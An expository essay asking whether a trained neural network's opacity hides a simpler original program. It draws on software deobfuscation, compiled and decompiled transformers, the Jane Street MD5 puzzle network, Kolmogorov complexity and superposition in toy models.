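# Whether a trained neural network has a simpler original program behind its opacity

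## What does deobfuscation recover, and what is being asked about networks?

Deobfuscation is a branch of reverse engineering that turns a program someone has deliberately made hard to read into a simpler program that behaves the same way. People who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs often describe their work in similar terms, saying they hope to find a readable procedure behind a block of unreadable numbers. An obfuscated program certainly had a readable original, because a programmer wrote one, but whether a neural network has such a procedure behind it is an open question. The answer depends a good deal on what "behind" means.

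### Source code, binaries and packing

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, with names for the quantities, comments for colleagues, and loops and conditions laid out so that a person can follow them. A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler translates it into machine code, a long sequence of elementary instructions. Companies ship the resulting file, called the binary. Compilation removes variable names and types and turns the named fields of a data structure into bare memory offsets, as *Behavioral Containment* (2026) explains when matching binaries to source code. A decompiler reverses the translation as far as it can, inserting placeholders for missing names, such as FUN_0013a1f0 for a function and param_1 for an input.

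Many different source texts compile to the same binary. Adding a comment, for instance, does not change the binary. It is therefore impossible to tell from the binary alone which text the programmer wrote. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 405 studies, states that decompilation does not in general recover the unique original source. It builds a higher-level version from the information that survived compilation. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical goal as a functionally equivalent program that a human can read.

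All of that happens without anyone trying to hide anything. Obfuscation hides a program's workings deliberately, and people use it to protect licence checks as well as malware. One common technique is packing, which compresses or encrypts the finished binary and attaches a small loader to it. When a user starts the program, the loader restores the original code and jumps to its starting point, as *Generic Unpacking of Self-modifying, Aggressive, Packed Binary Programs* (2009) describes. The packed file still contains the complete original, so an analyst can let the program run and copy the restored code out of memory.

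Recovery can then be exact. Ubuntu's *upx-ucl* manual page for the packer UPX lists an option that requires unpacking to return a byte-identical file, with a warning that not every file format supports it. But unpacking only recovers the binary that went into the packer, which had usually already lost the programmer's names and comments.

### One obscured sum

Other techniques rewrite the code itself. Take the expression

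(x XOR y) + 2(x AND y).

XOR and AND work on the binary digits of two numbers, column by column. XOR gives 1 where the two digits differ, and AND gives 1 where both digits are 1. Let x be 6 and y be 3, in binary 110 and 011. Then x XOR y is 101, which is 5, and x AND y is 010, which is 2. The expression (x XOR y) + 2·(x AND y) is therefore 5 + 2·2 = 9, which equals 6 + 3.

The expression equals x + y because it splits ordinary addition into two parts. XOR adds each column and ignores the carries. AND marks the columns that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left.

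Specialists call such mixtures mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026) gives the same identity, rearranged as x XOR y = (x + y) − 2(x AND y), as one of several rewrites that complicate an expression without changing its result. These expressions are hard to simplify because neither the laws of arithmetic nor the laws of logic cover both addition and XOR. One large class consists of "linear" expressions, which are sums of terms that each multiply a constant by a purely bitwise expression. In *Efficient Deobfuscation of Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions*, Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler (2022) prove that two linear expressions agree on all inputs if and only if they agree whenever every variable is 0 or 1. With two variables, that takes four checks. The obscured expression and x + y both give 0,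 1, 1 and 2 on the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), so they are equal for all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers.

The simplification is certain, but what it has recovered is less clear. The programmer may have written x + y, or y + x, or price + tax with a comment about rounding. The programmer may even have written the long form on purpose, in which case the "deobfuscated" version is simpler than the original.

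Researchers can report how often they recover the original expression only because they already know it. *Simplification of General Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler, 2023), a later paper on harder, nonlinear expressions, reduced most of the expressions in the widely used public test sets to their "ground truths", the simple expressions recorded alongside the disguised ones. An analyst with new malware has no such record and can only check that the simplified code behaves like the obfuscated code.

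### When the original code never reappears

Virtualisation shows the difference between the two targets even more clearly. The obfuscator translates the machine code into instructions for an invented processor and ships an interpreter for that processor in the same file. In *Deobfuscation of Virtualization-obfuscated Code through Symbolic Execution and Compilation Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) point out that virtualised code, unlike packed code, never restores the original in memory while it runs, so an analyst cannot copy the original from there. They recorded the instructions that the program executed, summarised what each piece of the interpreter did, translated the summaries into C, and used an ordinary compiler to remove the redundancy.

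Obfuscation had turned a one-instruction program into 357 executed instructions, and their method cut these to 7. Obfuscation had also expanded a small text-encoding program from 485 instructions to 107,998, which the method reduced to 2,876, still about six times the original length. In another of their samples, the method recovered most of the arithmetic as written, but produced XOR and subtraction in a different form with the same effect.

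Kim, Lee and Cho (2026), in *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis*, virtualised a program that computes r = x + y, the same sum as above. They found 83 separate interpreter routines in the recorded run and extracted the expression x + y from them. In larger tests, they used a solver to compare the recovered expressions with the values that the original binary left in its registers. They counted a case as correct if the two were logically equivalent, regardless of the original's text. By that standard, they recovered 1,048 of 1,051 programs with twenty instructions correctly.

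The leftover length is more a weakness of particular methods than a general rule. *Symbolic deobfuscation*, a 2018 paper by Salwan, Bardin and Potet, describes recovering code that is semantically identical to the original and close to it in size. But *Malware deobfuscation*, a 2017 conference talk by Bardin, David and Marion, takes it as given that recovering the original program is "generally impossible" and defines deobfuscation as making a program's behaviour more intelligible. People who apply the term to neural networks should use this modest definition too.

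### Weights, activations, features

A neural network computes a function by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, and large models have billions of them. The activations are the numbers the neurons produce for a given input, so they change from input to input.

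Engineers set a network's weights by gradient descent rather than by hand. They start with random values, run the network on examples, and measure its error with a formula called the loss. They then use calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. The training program makes these small changes to all the weights and repeats the cycle many times.

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, the philosophers Duede and Davey (2024) distinguish the training procedure, which students write themselves in a first course, from the trained network, whose rules for turning inputs into outputs nobody can survey. Duede (2022) notes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that every weight can be inspected, but that this does not help because the mathematical expression generally has no intelligible reading. He adds that one cannot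 know which algorithm a network implements precisely because the algorithm developed on its own during training. That last step seems too quick, because malware analysts sometimes work out programs they did not write, though they do know that somebody wrote them.

A *feature* is roughly a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. In an image network, the presence of a car might be a feature. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes the network much harder to read than if each feature had its own neuron.

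*Superposition* is the leading explanation. A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if each feature gets a direction instead of a neuron and the directions overlap a little. For example, two neurons can be the axes of a plane, and three features can be arrows of length 1 in that plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along each arrow gives 1 for that feature and −½ for the other two. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the layer recovers the active feature exactly. If two features are active together, each measures only ½ because they interfere with each other. The scheme therefore works best when features rarely occur together. The further claim that such a layer is a compressed version of some larger network with a neuron for every feature needs its own evidence.

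### The network as a binary

The standard source for the comparison with reverse engineering is Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), which describes a network's parameters (its weights and similar trained numbers) as "in some sense a binary computer program". In the same analogy, the architecture (the fixed plan of layers and connections) corresponds to the processor or virtual machine that runs the program. Activations correspond to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction corresponds to a variable.

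Olah means the comparison with reverse engineering seriously. A network that processes text or images has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by listing what it does on each. Reverse engineers have the same problem with ordinary software, but they can study the code, which is a finite description that does not grow with the number of inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description. To use it, he argues, one must first divide the activations into parts that can be understood independently, much as an engineer must work out which stretches of memory hold which variable. He expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

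Olah's table of correspondences has no row for source code or a compiler. He doesn't claim that a network was compiled from anything, though his comparison to a *compiled* binary can suggest it, or that the finite description has a much shorter equivalent. His argument does require that networks break down into independent, understandable features, which he introduces as something to "assume for a moment". If this holds, a network may have an orderly description that is still about as long as the parameters themselves. He compares large models to a compiled operating system, which is long but which engineers can eventually understand.

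### Three different questions

A network small enough to check by hand shows what needs separating. It takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and has two neurons:

- a = ReLU(x + y)
- b = ReLU(x + y − 1)

Its output is a − 2b. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so on single digits the network computes XOR.

Suppose that an engineer wrote the line "return 1 if x differs from y, otherwise 0", and that software converted this line into the two neurons. The network then has a *historical original*, an earlier program from which someone made the opaque object. Now suppose that another engineer started from random weights and trained on the four examples, and that gradient descent happened to produce exactly the same weights. Only the first network came from that line of code. No study of the weights could tell these two networks apart, because whether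 a network has a historical original depends on how it was made.

An *equivalent program* gives the same outputs as the network, whatever happens inside. There are many such programs, including "return 1 if x differs from y", "add x and y and take the remainder on division by 2", and a table with four rows. All three correctly describe the network's behaviour in both of the stories above.

An *implemented program* has to match the network's internals as well. One program that does is "count the ones, find how much the count exceeds one, and subtract twice the excess", because neuron a holds the count and neuron b holds the excess. The match also holds when we intervene on the network. If we force b to zero on input (1,1), the output becomes 2, which is what the program gives without the subtraction. The program "return 1 if x differs from y" contains no count or excess, so it can't be used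 to predict what forcing b to zero will do. In the first engineer's case, then, the line that was the historical original is not the program the network runs.

In *Mathematical Informatics*, the computer scientist Thomas Seiller (2026) uses Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers to illustrate the old distinction between a function and the method used to compute it. One version of the algorithm repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. The other finds that remainder by repeated subtraction. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but the reverse isn't true, because a program might compute remainders another way. The same code can therefore implement several algorithms, some specified in more detail than others, so there may be a family of implemented programs rather than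 a single one.

### Shorter in what language, on which inputs, and how exactly?

A trained network always has an equivalent program, since the network is itself a program. For a finite set of inputs, a lookup table is another. Only a simpler program would be a discovery. Simplicity is usually measured by *description length*, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. The length of the shortest program that outputs a given object is the object's *Kolmogorov complexity*. A million zeros have a very short program, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Descriptions of the same function can differ just as widely in length. For example, the expression "x + y" computes the same sums as a table with 2⁶⁴ rows, one for each pair of 32-bit numbers.

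The description language has to be fixed first, because otherwise anyone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the network. A network's shortest descriptions in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. That constant hardly matters for a network with billions of weights, but it would be much larger than the description of the two-neuron network.

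One also has to decide whether to describe a network's behavior or its weights, because a short program for the behavior need not give a short way to write down the weights. For example, a huge network whose weights are all zero in the last layer and random everywhere else always outputs zero. The program "return 0" is equivalent to it, but the random weights remain incompressible.

Whether a network and a program are equivalent depends on which inputs are allowed. The little network and "x differs from y" agree whenever x and y are each 0 or 1. But for x = 2 and y = 0, the network gives 2 − 2·1 = 0 and the program gives 1, so they are not equivalent on all whole numbers. For real networks, one could restrict the comparison to natural inputs, the sentences or photographs that actually occur. Olah says he was once quite invested in this idea, but he now doubts that it makes the problem small.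 He points out that an arbitrary object can enter a photograph from any side, so even natural images vary in a great many directions.

Finally, we need to set an error tolerance. Gradient descent seldom produces round numbers. A trained version of the little network might multiply b by −1.98 instead of −2, and then the output for (1,1) is 0.02 instead of 0. If errors up to 0.05 are acceptable, the one-line program still matches the network. If no error is acceptable, any equivalent program must include the extra decimals, and a large network could have billions of them.

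Shorter is not always easier to read, either. Comments and good names make a program longer, and some very short programs are riddles. Seiller wants both qualities at once. He asks what separates an algorithm from a mere program, and takes neural networks as the hard case, since one could call the full list of a network's matrices an algorithm if one liked. His answer is that an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. In his framework an algorithm is a finite diagram of steps with an operation written on each, and a program implements it if one obtains the program by replacing every operation with a piece of code that carries it out. The program P then has a succinct algorithm A if

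size(A) ≤ f(size(P)),

where f is a function fixed in advance that grows more slowly than size itself. With the square root as f, a program of a million symbols would need an algorithm of at most a thousand. Halving the length would not qualify, because f(n)/n has to shrink towards zero.

Because the pieces of code have to fit the diagram, this is closer to an implemented program than to an equivalent one. The definition is useful, but researchers can't yet apply it to a particular network. Seiller leaves the choice of f open, and for a single network of a given size, the result depends almost entirely on that choice. The permitted operations matter just as much. If "run this network" were allowed as an operation, a one-step diagram would be a succinct algorithm for any network. His link to Kolmogorov complexity avoids this by assuming a fixed procedure that expands the algorithm into the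 program. The definition also requires an exact match. Seiller leaves implementation up to some error for future work, but that is the case that matters for trained networks, which have values like −1.98.

Seiller derives from the definition that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs get longer. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ strings that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 512 can have a description that saves ten bits. Larger savings are rarer still. Seiller concludes that one should not expect succinct algorithms from "generic parameter configurations" of large networks. That is a fair conclusion about generic configurations, but a trained network is not one, because gradient descent selected its weights to fit data with a good deal of structure. By the same count, nearly every long string of machine code is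 incompressible, yet programmers write compressible ones every day. Counting cannot establish whether gradient descent does so too, since that depends on training and on the particular network.

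## Does a trained network's history contain an original program?

Some neural networks certainly have an original program, because somebody wrote the program first and then converted it into weights. Such networks are rare, and people build them mainly as puzzles or as test material for researchers. They show how much of an original program can be recovered when we know that it exists.

### A hash function written into weights

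The trading firm Jane Street published such a network as a puzzle, probably in February 2025. Solvers received all its weights and one sample input, "vegetable dog", for which the output is 0. The network outputs 0 for almost every input, and its designers made sure that nobody could find an exception by following gradients back from the output. A note on the puzzle page suggested starting with the last two layers. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), one solver's write-up, counts 2,721 layers of weights and 55 inputs, one for each character, in a 1.1-gigabyte file.

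The account by Jane Street follows a student named Alex, who saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers. Gradient descent would hardly have produced that, so a person must have designed the network. The last two layers turned out to be an equality test. To compare a byte v with a target t, three neurons compute

ReLU(v − t + 1), ReLU(v − t) and ReLU(v − t − 1),

and the last layer adds them with weights 1, −2 and 1. If v equals t, the sum is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. If v is one too high, the sum is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and the terms cancel for larger values as well. If v is too low, all three neurons give 0. (The two-neuron XOR network in the previous section is the same device with t = 1 and the third neuron left out.) The network makes this comparison for sixteen bytes, adds the results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all sixteen match. Anyone can read the target bytes from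 the biases, the constants that the neurons add to their sums.

The other layers were harder. Alex spent hours looking for readable parts and found none, so he translated the network into constraints for an automatic solver and tried to shrink the problem. Many neurons only copied a number from one layer to the next, so he merged them. This and similar steps reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. He then worked out the largest value each node could take and switched to a solver for yes-or-no variables. In a day it cut 200,000 variables to 20,000, still too many for brute force, and it got no further.

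Thinking about the puzzle's author helped in the end. Someone who wanted to defeat automatic search would probably choose a function that is hard to run backwards. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical blocks. Alex asked ChatGPT for common hash functions, which turn a message into a short, scrambled value, compared their outputs with the activations in the second-to-last layer, and found that MD5 matched.

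The solver stopped at 20,000 variables, although a programmer can write MD5 in a page or two. Alex found this far shorter program by recognising MD5. So when a method fails to shorten a network, that is only weak evidence that nothing shorter exists.

For inputs longer than 32 characters, however, the network's output differed from MD5. Alex paired the network's neurons with MD5's variables and traced the error to the first seven layers, which store the length of the message. A length of 384 bits should be stored as the four bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. Jane Street told him the error was unintentional. The historical original is therefore MD5, while the implemented program is MD5 with a faulty length field, and the two agree only on inputs of up to 32 characters.

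Alex knew the function and the target hash, but still didn't know which input makes the network output 1. MD5 is hard to invert by design, and the bug did not help. The puzzle's wording hinted at two lowercase English words, so he hashed one pair after another. A list of the 10,000 most popular words failed, but a larger list succeeded. The answer, according to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, is "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Someone can evidently know a network's program and still be unable to answer a simple question about it. Here the difficulty came from MD5, and having the source code would not have reduced it.

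### Compiling programs into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated the step from program to weights for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a character, a word or part of a word) in its input. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers transform the numbers at each position separately. The programming language RASP has operations that correspond to these layers. An elementwise operation applies a function at every position. A "select" marks which positions feed into which, and an "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions.

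The Tracr paper's running example computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", an elementwise operation first gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, a select then marks that position and all earlier ones, and an aggregate averages the marked values, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the elementwise operation into an MLP layer and the select and aggregate into an attention layer. It gives each variable its own directions, with no overlap between variables. The compiled network uses 14 numbers per position, 12 for the input and one for each of the two variables. It has four layers, but the first and last do nothing and exist only because the layout alternates attention and MLP layers.

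Lindner and colleagues propose using these networks to check whether interpretability tools find the right answer, because we know in advance which program each network implements. But even Tracr discards information about the source text. It merges consecutive elementwise operations, so a program that doubles a number and then adds 1 compiles to the same weights as a program that does both in one step. For variables with a fixed set of values, it replaces the programmer's formula with a lookup table.

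Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to recover programs from the weight matrices of compiled networks. For training data, they generated random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them with Tracr, collecting about 533,000 pairs of programs and networks. On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the model's outputs were valid code and 73% were functionally equivalent to the source, but only 26% were identical to it.

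Deobfuscation also can't avoid the kind of gap seen between 73% and 26%. In an example from the paper, the true program and the decompiled one differ in a single place, where one takes the absolute value of a number and the other replaces negative numbers with zero. The number is a count and can't be negative, so the two programs are interchangeable. Presumably both would compile to the same lookup table, and then no decompiler could tell which of them the programmer had written.

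The 73% figure may also slightly overstate how well the method works. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% behaved like at least one other program in the sample on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were textual duplicates. A decompiler that has learned the common behaviours will do well on such a test. Thurnherr and Riesen also note that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, that a person may need several minutes to work out what even a 12-line RASP program does, and that Tracr's sparse, orderly weights look nothing like the dense weights that training produces.

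The last difference is less fundamental than it looks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method from 2024 to translate Tracr's output into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. These transformers still come from an original program, but their weights no longer have the whole numbers that a solver like Alex could notice. Conversely, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts short programs from small transformers that were never compiled from a program.

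### Is the dataset the source code?

An ordinary network, such as a chatbot or an image classifier, comes from a training program, a dataset and a random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Together these form a program in the full sense, because running them produces the weights. They are the best candidate for an original program in the network's history, since nobody writes a program for the chatbot or classifier itself and compiles it into weights.

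Andrej Karpathy argued for this view in his essay *Software 2.0* (2017). He treats the dataset and a rough architecture as source code, which training compiles into a binary, the finished weights. This describes well how engineers work. If a classifier mistakes foxes for dogs, they add pictures of foxes and retrain it rather than editing its weights by hand. Programmers similarly edit the source and recompile.

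But source code specifies more than a dataset does. The rules of a programming language determine what a program must do on every input, so we can tell when a compiler has made a mistake. Similarly, we can identify the fault in the Jane Street network because MD5 defines the correct output for a 40-character message. A dataset specifies outputs only for its own examples. The four examples used to train the XOR network in the previous section don't include x = 2 and y = 0, so two networks that fit all four can give different outputs for that input without either being wrong.

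Training data also lacks source code's step-by-step correspondence with the finished program. A debugger can often trace a machine instruction back to the line of code it came from. A training example changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and many other examples change the same weights. The dataset is the source in the sense that engineers edit it to change the network, but someone who read all of it would still not know how the network tells a fox from a dog.

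### A compact rule and a complicated world

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Duede and Davey draw the same contrast, but Lillicrap and Kording also ask what causes it.

Their argument depends on compactness, which they regard as necessary (so far, at least) for meaningful understanding. A compact description lets people communicate an idea, vary it and apply it to new problems. By their test, a good description of a trained network should let a programmer write a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly in high-level code, without training a network. Nobody had a description that met this test in 2019.

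Lillicrap and Kording then ask which tasks allow compact solutions. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. People have long tried to distil the game into books, without much success, and Lillicrap and Kording suggest that this is because its rules of thumb are "heavy tailed", meaning that after a player learns any small number of them, the rest still carry a lot of information about how to play better. They also argue that with 800 moves and 100 options at each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, so a piece of knowledge that rules out half of them achieves almost nothing.

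Their other example is balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. One can't derive these facts from a general principle or from each other. People know about roughly 30,000 categories of objects and have a similar stock of facts about each. Most of the information in a working model therefore comes from the world, so the model can't be compressed if the world can't be. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that one can at best divide the description of such a system into compact principles (architecture, learning rule, objective) and a large body of data that nobody can shorten. They recommend that neuroscientists study how brains learn before trying to read what brains have learned.

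They also consider an objection from physics. Nobody can describe every atom in a gas, yet temperature and pressure describe the gas well enough to predict and control it, so perhaps networks have a similar middle level. They reply that atoms are all alike and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces going back to the animal's birth. They think a rough middle-level account may still be useful, but that it could not recognise objects or play Go by itself.

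The balloon example is convincing, but the Go example has two problems. A function can have a huge number of cases without being complicated, as the earlier example of x + y shows. More importantly, everything about good play in Go follows from the game's short rules, whereas facts about clowns don't follow from any set of rules.

### How long is the recipe?

Kolmogorov complexity makes this difference precise. Let T be the training program, D the data, s the seed and w the weights they produce. Now consider the program "run T on D with seed s and print the result". It outputs w, and it consists of T, D, s and a short fixed instruction. The shortest program that outputs w can't be longer than this one, so

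K(w) ≤ |T| + |D| + |s| + c,

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the bars stand for length in bits, and c is a constant for the fixed instruction. (Each part needs an encoding that shows where it ends, which adds a few bits.) Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the general rule behind this, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. A deterministic procedure f can't add more to the complexity of x than roughly its own length. Training has to be deterministic for the bound to hold exactly. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding, so an exact recipe would have to fix that order too.

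For a large language model, the bound is true but useless, because writing down the weights takes less space than writing down the training data. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, which fill 140 gigabytes, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Even if good compression gets the text down to 3 bits per token, the data fill 3,750 gigabytes.

Finzi and colleagues get a better figure by counting only the information the network absorbs from the data. At each training step, they subtract the finished network's loss on the next piece of data from the current network's loss on it, then add up the differences. On a graph of the loss, this sum is the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens, then stays there. The area is ½ × 5 × 1,000,000 = 2.5 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes,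 no matter how many weights the network has. Finzi and colleagues warn that this estimate is not rigorous. Their more careful method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and records only what the student could not have predicted about the samples. It usually gives a figure several times smaller. Both methods describe the weights by replaying a training run, so they are recipes as well.

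Go is the opposite case. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without human games, so D is practically empty. As an invented but plausible example, if the rules and training code, including the numerical routines they need, take 1 megabyte and the seed takes 8 bytes, then K(w) is at most about 1 megabyte. If the network has 20 million 32-bit weights, they fill 80 megabytes, 80 times as much. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about chess, whose rules fit into a few hundred bytes while AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of parameters.

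A Go network trained by self-play is therefore highly compressible, contrary to what Lillicrap and Kording's example suggests. The program "carry out the training, then feed the position to the resulting network" is even a simpler equivalent in the strict sense of the previous section, because it is far shorter than the network and gives the same output on every position. But nobody would call this deobfuscation, since the program takes thousands of processor hours to recreate the same unreadable weights and then uses them.

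### Short programs that take a long time

The recipe is a poor explanation because description length ignores running time. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure of running time called *logical depth*, which Finzi and colleagues summarise as the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce an object. The million zeros and the million coin flips of the previous section are both shallow, since the shortest program for either one prints it quickly. An object is deep if it has a short program that takes very long to produce it. A self-play network looks like a good example, although nobody has ruled out a quick, equally short program that produces the same weights.

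A short program can find the best move in chess or Go by examining every possible continuation to the end. It would play better than any trained network, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no computer could finish the search. A network has to choose its move within a fixed and fairly small number of operations. Its millions of weights at least partly encode shortcuts for the full search, which it can't complete within that limit.

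Finzi and colleagues build this limit into their measure, *epiplexity*. Given some data and a time limit, they consider only programs that finish in time and choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the number of bits needed to record the data using it. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining bits count as randomness. A tighter time limit may require a longer program.

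The researchers tested the idea on cellular automata. Each one is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a rule that updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. The researchers trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, as if the output were random. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three generating programs are equally short, so their length doesn't predict how much a network will have to learn from their output.

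In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 updates and compared two kinds of network. The first kind, which predicted the final row directly, improved with more computing, and for a while its estimated description length also grew. The second kind wrote out intermediate rows first. It did worse with little computing, but beyond a certain amount it suddenly did better, and its estimated description length fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks learned to track patterns that travel along the row and collide, while the others learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. They inferred this from the losses and code lengths and did not look inside the networks. If they are right, a network can learn a longer program than the one that produced its data because it has too few steps to run the short one.

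A network may even need a procedure that its data source never used. The researchers borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a detective novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. Their own version uses random sequences built from eight symbols. The generating program draws a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, produces a sequence of 512 symbols from it, and shows the network the sequence along with only part of the table. The generator just looks up probabilities, so its code contains no procedure for estimating them. To predict well, the network must both look up the probabilities it is shown and estimate the hidden ones from the symbols it has seen so far. The trained networks reached the loss that requires doing both.

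The history of an ordinary network does contain a program, but reading that program generally doesn't explain what the network does. For balloons, the program must include the facts themselves. The program for Go is short, and almost everything one would like to know is produced by running it.

### Code that nobody wrote

Machine code that no person wrote is a counterexample to the idea that a network without a readable original can't be understood, which Duede's argument in the previous section points toward. Malware is only a partial counterexample because it still has an author.

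Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that searches for the shortest machine code for a given function by trying sequences of instructions in order of length. It was tried on the sign function, which returns 1 for positive numbers, 0 for zero and −1 for negative numbers. A programmer would normally write this with comparisons and jumps, but the search found a version with four arithmetic instructions and no jumps. These instructions use a second storage cell, d, and the carry bit C, which the processor sets to 1 when an addition overflows or a subtraction has to borrow.

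| Instruction | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x to itself | C = 0 | C = 0 | C = 1 |
| Subtract d and C from d | d = 0, C = 0 | d = 0, C = 0 | d = −1, C = 1 |
| Subtract the doubled x and C from zero | C = 1 | C = 0 | C = 1 |
| Add d and C to d | d = 1 | d = 0 | d = −1 |

The code is puzzling at first, but it can be understood. The first instruction doubles x, which moves its top binary digit, the one that marks the sign, into the carry bit, C. The second uses that bit to set d to −1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others, whatever d contained before. The third leaves C at 1 unless x was zero. The last computes 2d + C, which is 0 + 1 = 1 for positive numbers, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and −2 + 1 = −1 for negative numbers. This explains every step for every input, although nobody had the explanation in mind when the code was produced.

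Massalin's readers had two advantages over someone who studies a trained network. They knew from the start which function the code computes, and they had only four instructions to explain because the search had tried the shortest candidates first. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights of a network whose size the engineers chose beforehand, and nothing in its plain form favours a solution that uses few of them.

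## Is a network in superposition a compressed copy of a larger, simpler one?

Some researchers think of a trained network as a compressed copy of a larger one, which nobody ever built but which would be much easier to read. Of the proposals in the field, this comes closest to a hidden original. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) hypothesizes that trained networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the larger network, every feature has its own neuron and no feature interferes with another. The real network holds the same features in superposition.

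The hypothesis suggests a procedure similar to decompiling. If we knew the direction of every feature, we could take the activations for an input, find the few features whose directions add up to them, and record the strength of each feature in its own slot. Elhage and colleagues call this "unfolding" the activations into those of the larger network. It depends on few features being active at once, because otherwise many combinations would add up to the same activations.

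Elhage and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks. They generated lists of numbers, most of them zero, passed each list through a layer with fewer dimensions than the list had entries, and trained the network to reproduce the list. Each entry represents a feature, and the whole list represents the activations of the hypothetical larger network. The experimenters therefore built that larger network into the data. The results show that gradient descent can find superposition when the data consist of sparse features. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

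### Three features in two dimensions

The first section described two neurons that store three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. The arrows (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2) are the columns of a weight matrix W with six numbers. To find out when this arrangement is worth its errors, suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and the true values.

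| Active features | Outputs after the ReLU | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − p)³ |
| One | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3p(1 − p)² |
| Two | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | 3p²(1 − p) |
| Three | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | p³ |

The average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The obvious alternative is to give two features a neuron each and drop the third. This gives an error of 1 whenever the third feature is active, so the average error is p. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the triangle's average error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.01, about 66 times as much. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle's average error is slightly higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.5.

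One can also give one feature its own neuron and store the other two in opposite directions on the remaining neuron. Those two features cancel when both are active, which gives an average error of 2p². The triangle is best when p is below ⅓, the opposite pair between ⅓ and ½, and dropping a feature above ½, so the best arrangement changes abruptly as the features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues found similar abrupt changes in trained networks, along with triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, though they suspect that some of this neat geometry is specific to their toy setting.

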